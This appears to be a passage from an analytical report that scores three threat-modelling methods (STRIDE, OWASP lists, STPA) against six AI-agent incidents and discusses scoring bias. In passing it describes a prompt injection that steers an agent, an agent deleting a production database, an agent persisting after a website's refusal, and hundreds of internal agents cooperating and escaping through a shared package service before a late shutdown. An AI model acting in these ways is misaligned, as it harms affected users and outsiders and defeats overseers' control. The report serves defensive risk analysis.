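The hazard-based approach for once has a published analysis that predates the incident. A June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues of a coding agent inside an AI company lists the safety team shutting the agent down too late as an unsafe action. OpenAI blocked the test 23 days after the alert of 27 June and accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. So the analysis anticipated an important part of the failure. However, its diagram contains a single agent, and nothing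 in it would have led a reader to ask whether hundreds of agents working on separate tasks might find each other and cooperate. The score is "broad".

### The scores and what they have in common

| Incident | Architecture-based | Threat-based | Hazard-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Broad (tampering, disclosure) | Named (manipulated data steers the agent) | Broad (data leaves the company) |
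| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Missed | Broad (misaligned behaviour) | Named ("delete" given when it should not be) |
| CVE-2026-25253, January 2026 | Named (false gateway, disclosed token) | Broad (identity and privilege abuse) | Broad (a stranger's command) |
| OpenClaw plugins, early 2026 | Named (marketplace, components) | Named (supply chain) | Named ("publish" comes too early) |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Missed | Broad (rogue agents) | Named (requests continue after refusal) |
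| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Named (shared package service) | Broad (rogue agents) | Broad (late shutdown) |
| Times named | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Points (named 2, broad 1, missed 0) | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The three approaches have similar totals, but their points come from different incidents. Three of the incidents (EchoLeak, the OpenClaw vulnerability and the plugins) involve an attacker or a flaw that an attacker could use. In the other three, an agent caused harm without an attacker directing it.

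| Points out of 6 | Architecture-based | Threat-based | Hazard-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, or a flaw for one to use | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| No attacker | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These results roughly fit how the approaches work. OWASP's lists consist mostly of attackers' methods, and an agent that misbehaves unprompted has to go under one of a few general headings. STRIDE works when the problem is a connection, which explains its good result on Artifactory even though no attacker was involved. It does badly when an agent misuses a permission or harms an outsider. STPA starts from commands, so it does best when a single command is the whole problem, as with the deletion. It does less well when data escapes by a route that people don't think of as a command.

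The threat-based approach never gets "missed", but that isn't much of an achievement. The list whose only entry is "something goes wrong" would score "broad" on all six incidents and collect 6 points, one fewer than the architecture-based approach. The points evidently give too much credit for broad categories. If a "named" is worth 1 and a "broad" is worth $\lambda$, somewhere between 0 and 1, the totals are

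$$\text{architecture} = 3 + \lambda \qquad \text{threat} = 2 + 4\lambda \qquad \text{hazard} = 3 + 3\lambda$$

The points in the table use $\lambda = 0.5$. When $\lambda$ is below one third, the architecture-based approach scores higher than the threat-based one. The hazard-based approach always scores highest, except for ties with the architecture-based approach at $\lambda = 0$, where broad categories count for nothing, and with the threat-based approach at $\lambda = 1$, where they count as much as specific ones. A low $\lambda$ seems right for a tester, because a heading such as "Rogue agents" gives little idea of what to try.

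### Changing one doubtful score for each approach

Each approach has at least one score that another analyst could reasonably change:

| Approach | Doubtful score | Alternative | Reason | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | Hugging Face, named | Broad | OpenAI knew about the connection and thought it safe | 6 |
| Threat-based | CVE-2026-25253, broad | Named | A careful tester might have followed the token wherever it went | 9 |
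| Hazard-based | Medicare portal, named | Broad | The analyst might not have listed harm to outsiders | 8 |

Of the eight ways to accept or reject these three changes, the hazard-based approach ranks first alone in two, ties with the threat-based approach in four, and ranks second to it in two. The order of the top two therefore depends on which changes are accepted.

The architecture-based approach comes last all eight times, but only because we let its doubtful score go down and not up. Its "broad" for EchoLeak could just as well go up, since one could argue that a good analyst would have followed the data from the mailbox to Copilot's reply and asked how it could get out. That would give the approach 8 points, level with the threat-based approach. If we count only "named" scores, any of the three approaches can finish alone in first place, depending on which changes we accept.

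The difference on incidents with no attacker is a little more robust. After all three changes, the hazard-based approach still leads on those incidents with 4 points, compared with 3 for the threat-based approach and 1 for the architecture-based approach. One more change, such as deciding that "Rogue agents" was specific enough to anticipate the Medicare breach, would remove that lead.

Together, the three approaches anticipate all six incidents if the doubtful scores are counted, and four if they are excluded. The difference is the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, which each have only one "named", and that score is doubtful. With the doubtful scores counted, an analyst who used both STRIDE and STPA would have had a specific lead on five incidents, all but EchoLeak.

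### Six cases and a known ending

Six incidents are too few to show which approach anticipates incidents best, even if every score is right. The threat-based and hazard-based approaches differ on only three of them. The threat-based approach scores higher on EchoLeak, and the hazard-based approach scores higher on the Replit deletion and the Medicare breach. Three incidents can't split more evenly than two to one, so this split is not evidence by itself that the hazard-based approach is better.

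The six incidents are not a random sample either. All are famous and well documented, and two involve OpenClaw and two involve OpenAI's internal agents. Including more vulnerability disclosures, which make up most of the public record, would have favored STRIDE and OWASP's lists, while including more accidental deletions would have favored STPA.

A deeper problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee once we know it happened. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The scores above could be affected by the same bias. We can easily write that an analyst "would have asked" about Artifactory when we know that hundreds of agents escaped through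 it. Having several people score the incidents separately would help expose careless judgements, but if they all knew what had happened, they could agree and still share the bias.

The bias probably helps STPA most, because the method produces so many scenarios. OWASP's Top 10 has ten entries. The STRIDE example for the office assistant had 67 questions, and an STPA of a small system with 20 commands can have 320 scenarios. Suppose one item on each list matches a later incident, and a tester has time to check 20 items chosen at random. The chance of reaching the right one is

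$$\text{Top 10: } 100\% \qquad \text{STRIDE: } \frac{20}{67} \approx 30\% \qquad \text{STPA: } \frac{20}{320} \approx 6\%$$

These figures exaggerate STPA's disadvantage, because each of its scenarios is more specific than an entry in the Top 10 and nobody would choose scenarios at random. An analyst who started with the worst losses would reach the deletion of a production database almost immediately, but might never reach a research agent that keeps trying a government website after a refusal. The table counts both incidents as "named" despite this difference.

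The limits on losses and commands were meant to reduce this flexibility, but the scorer who decided which losses were obvious already knew how the incidents ended. As a better check, researchers could invent six plausible failures for the same systems, describe them in the same detail, mix them with the six real ones, and give all twelve to scorers who had not heard of any of them. If the scorers marked an approach "named" as often for the invented failures as for the real ones, its score would reflect how wide a range of failures it can describe and would not show whether it leads people to the ones that occur.
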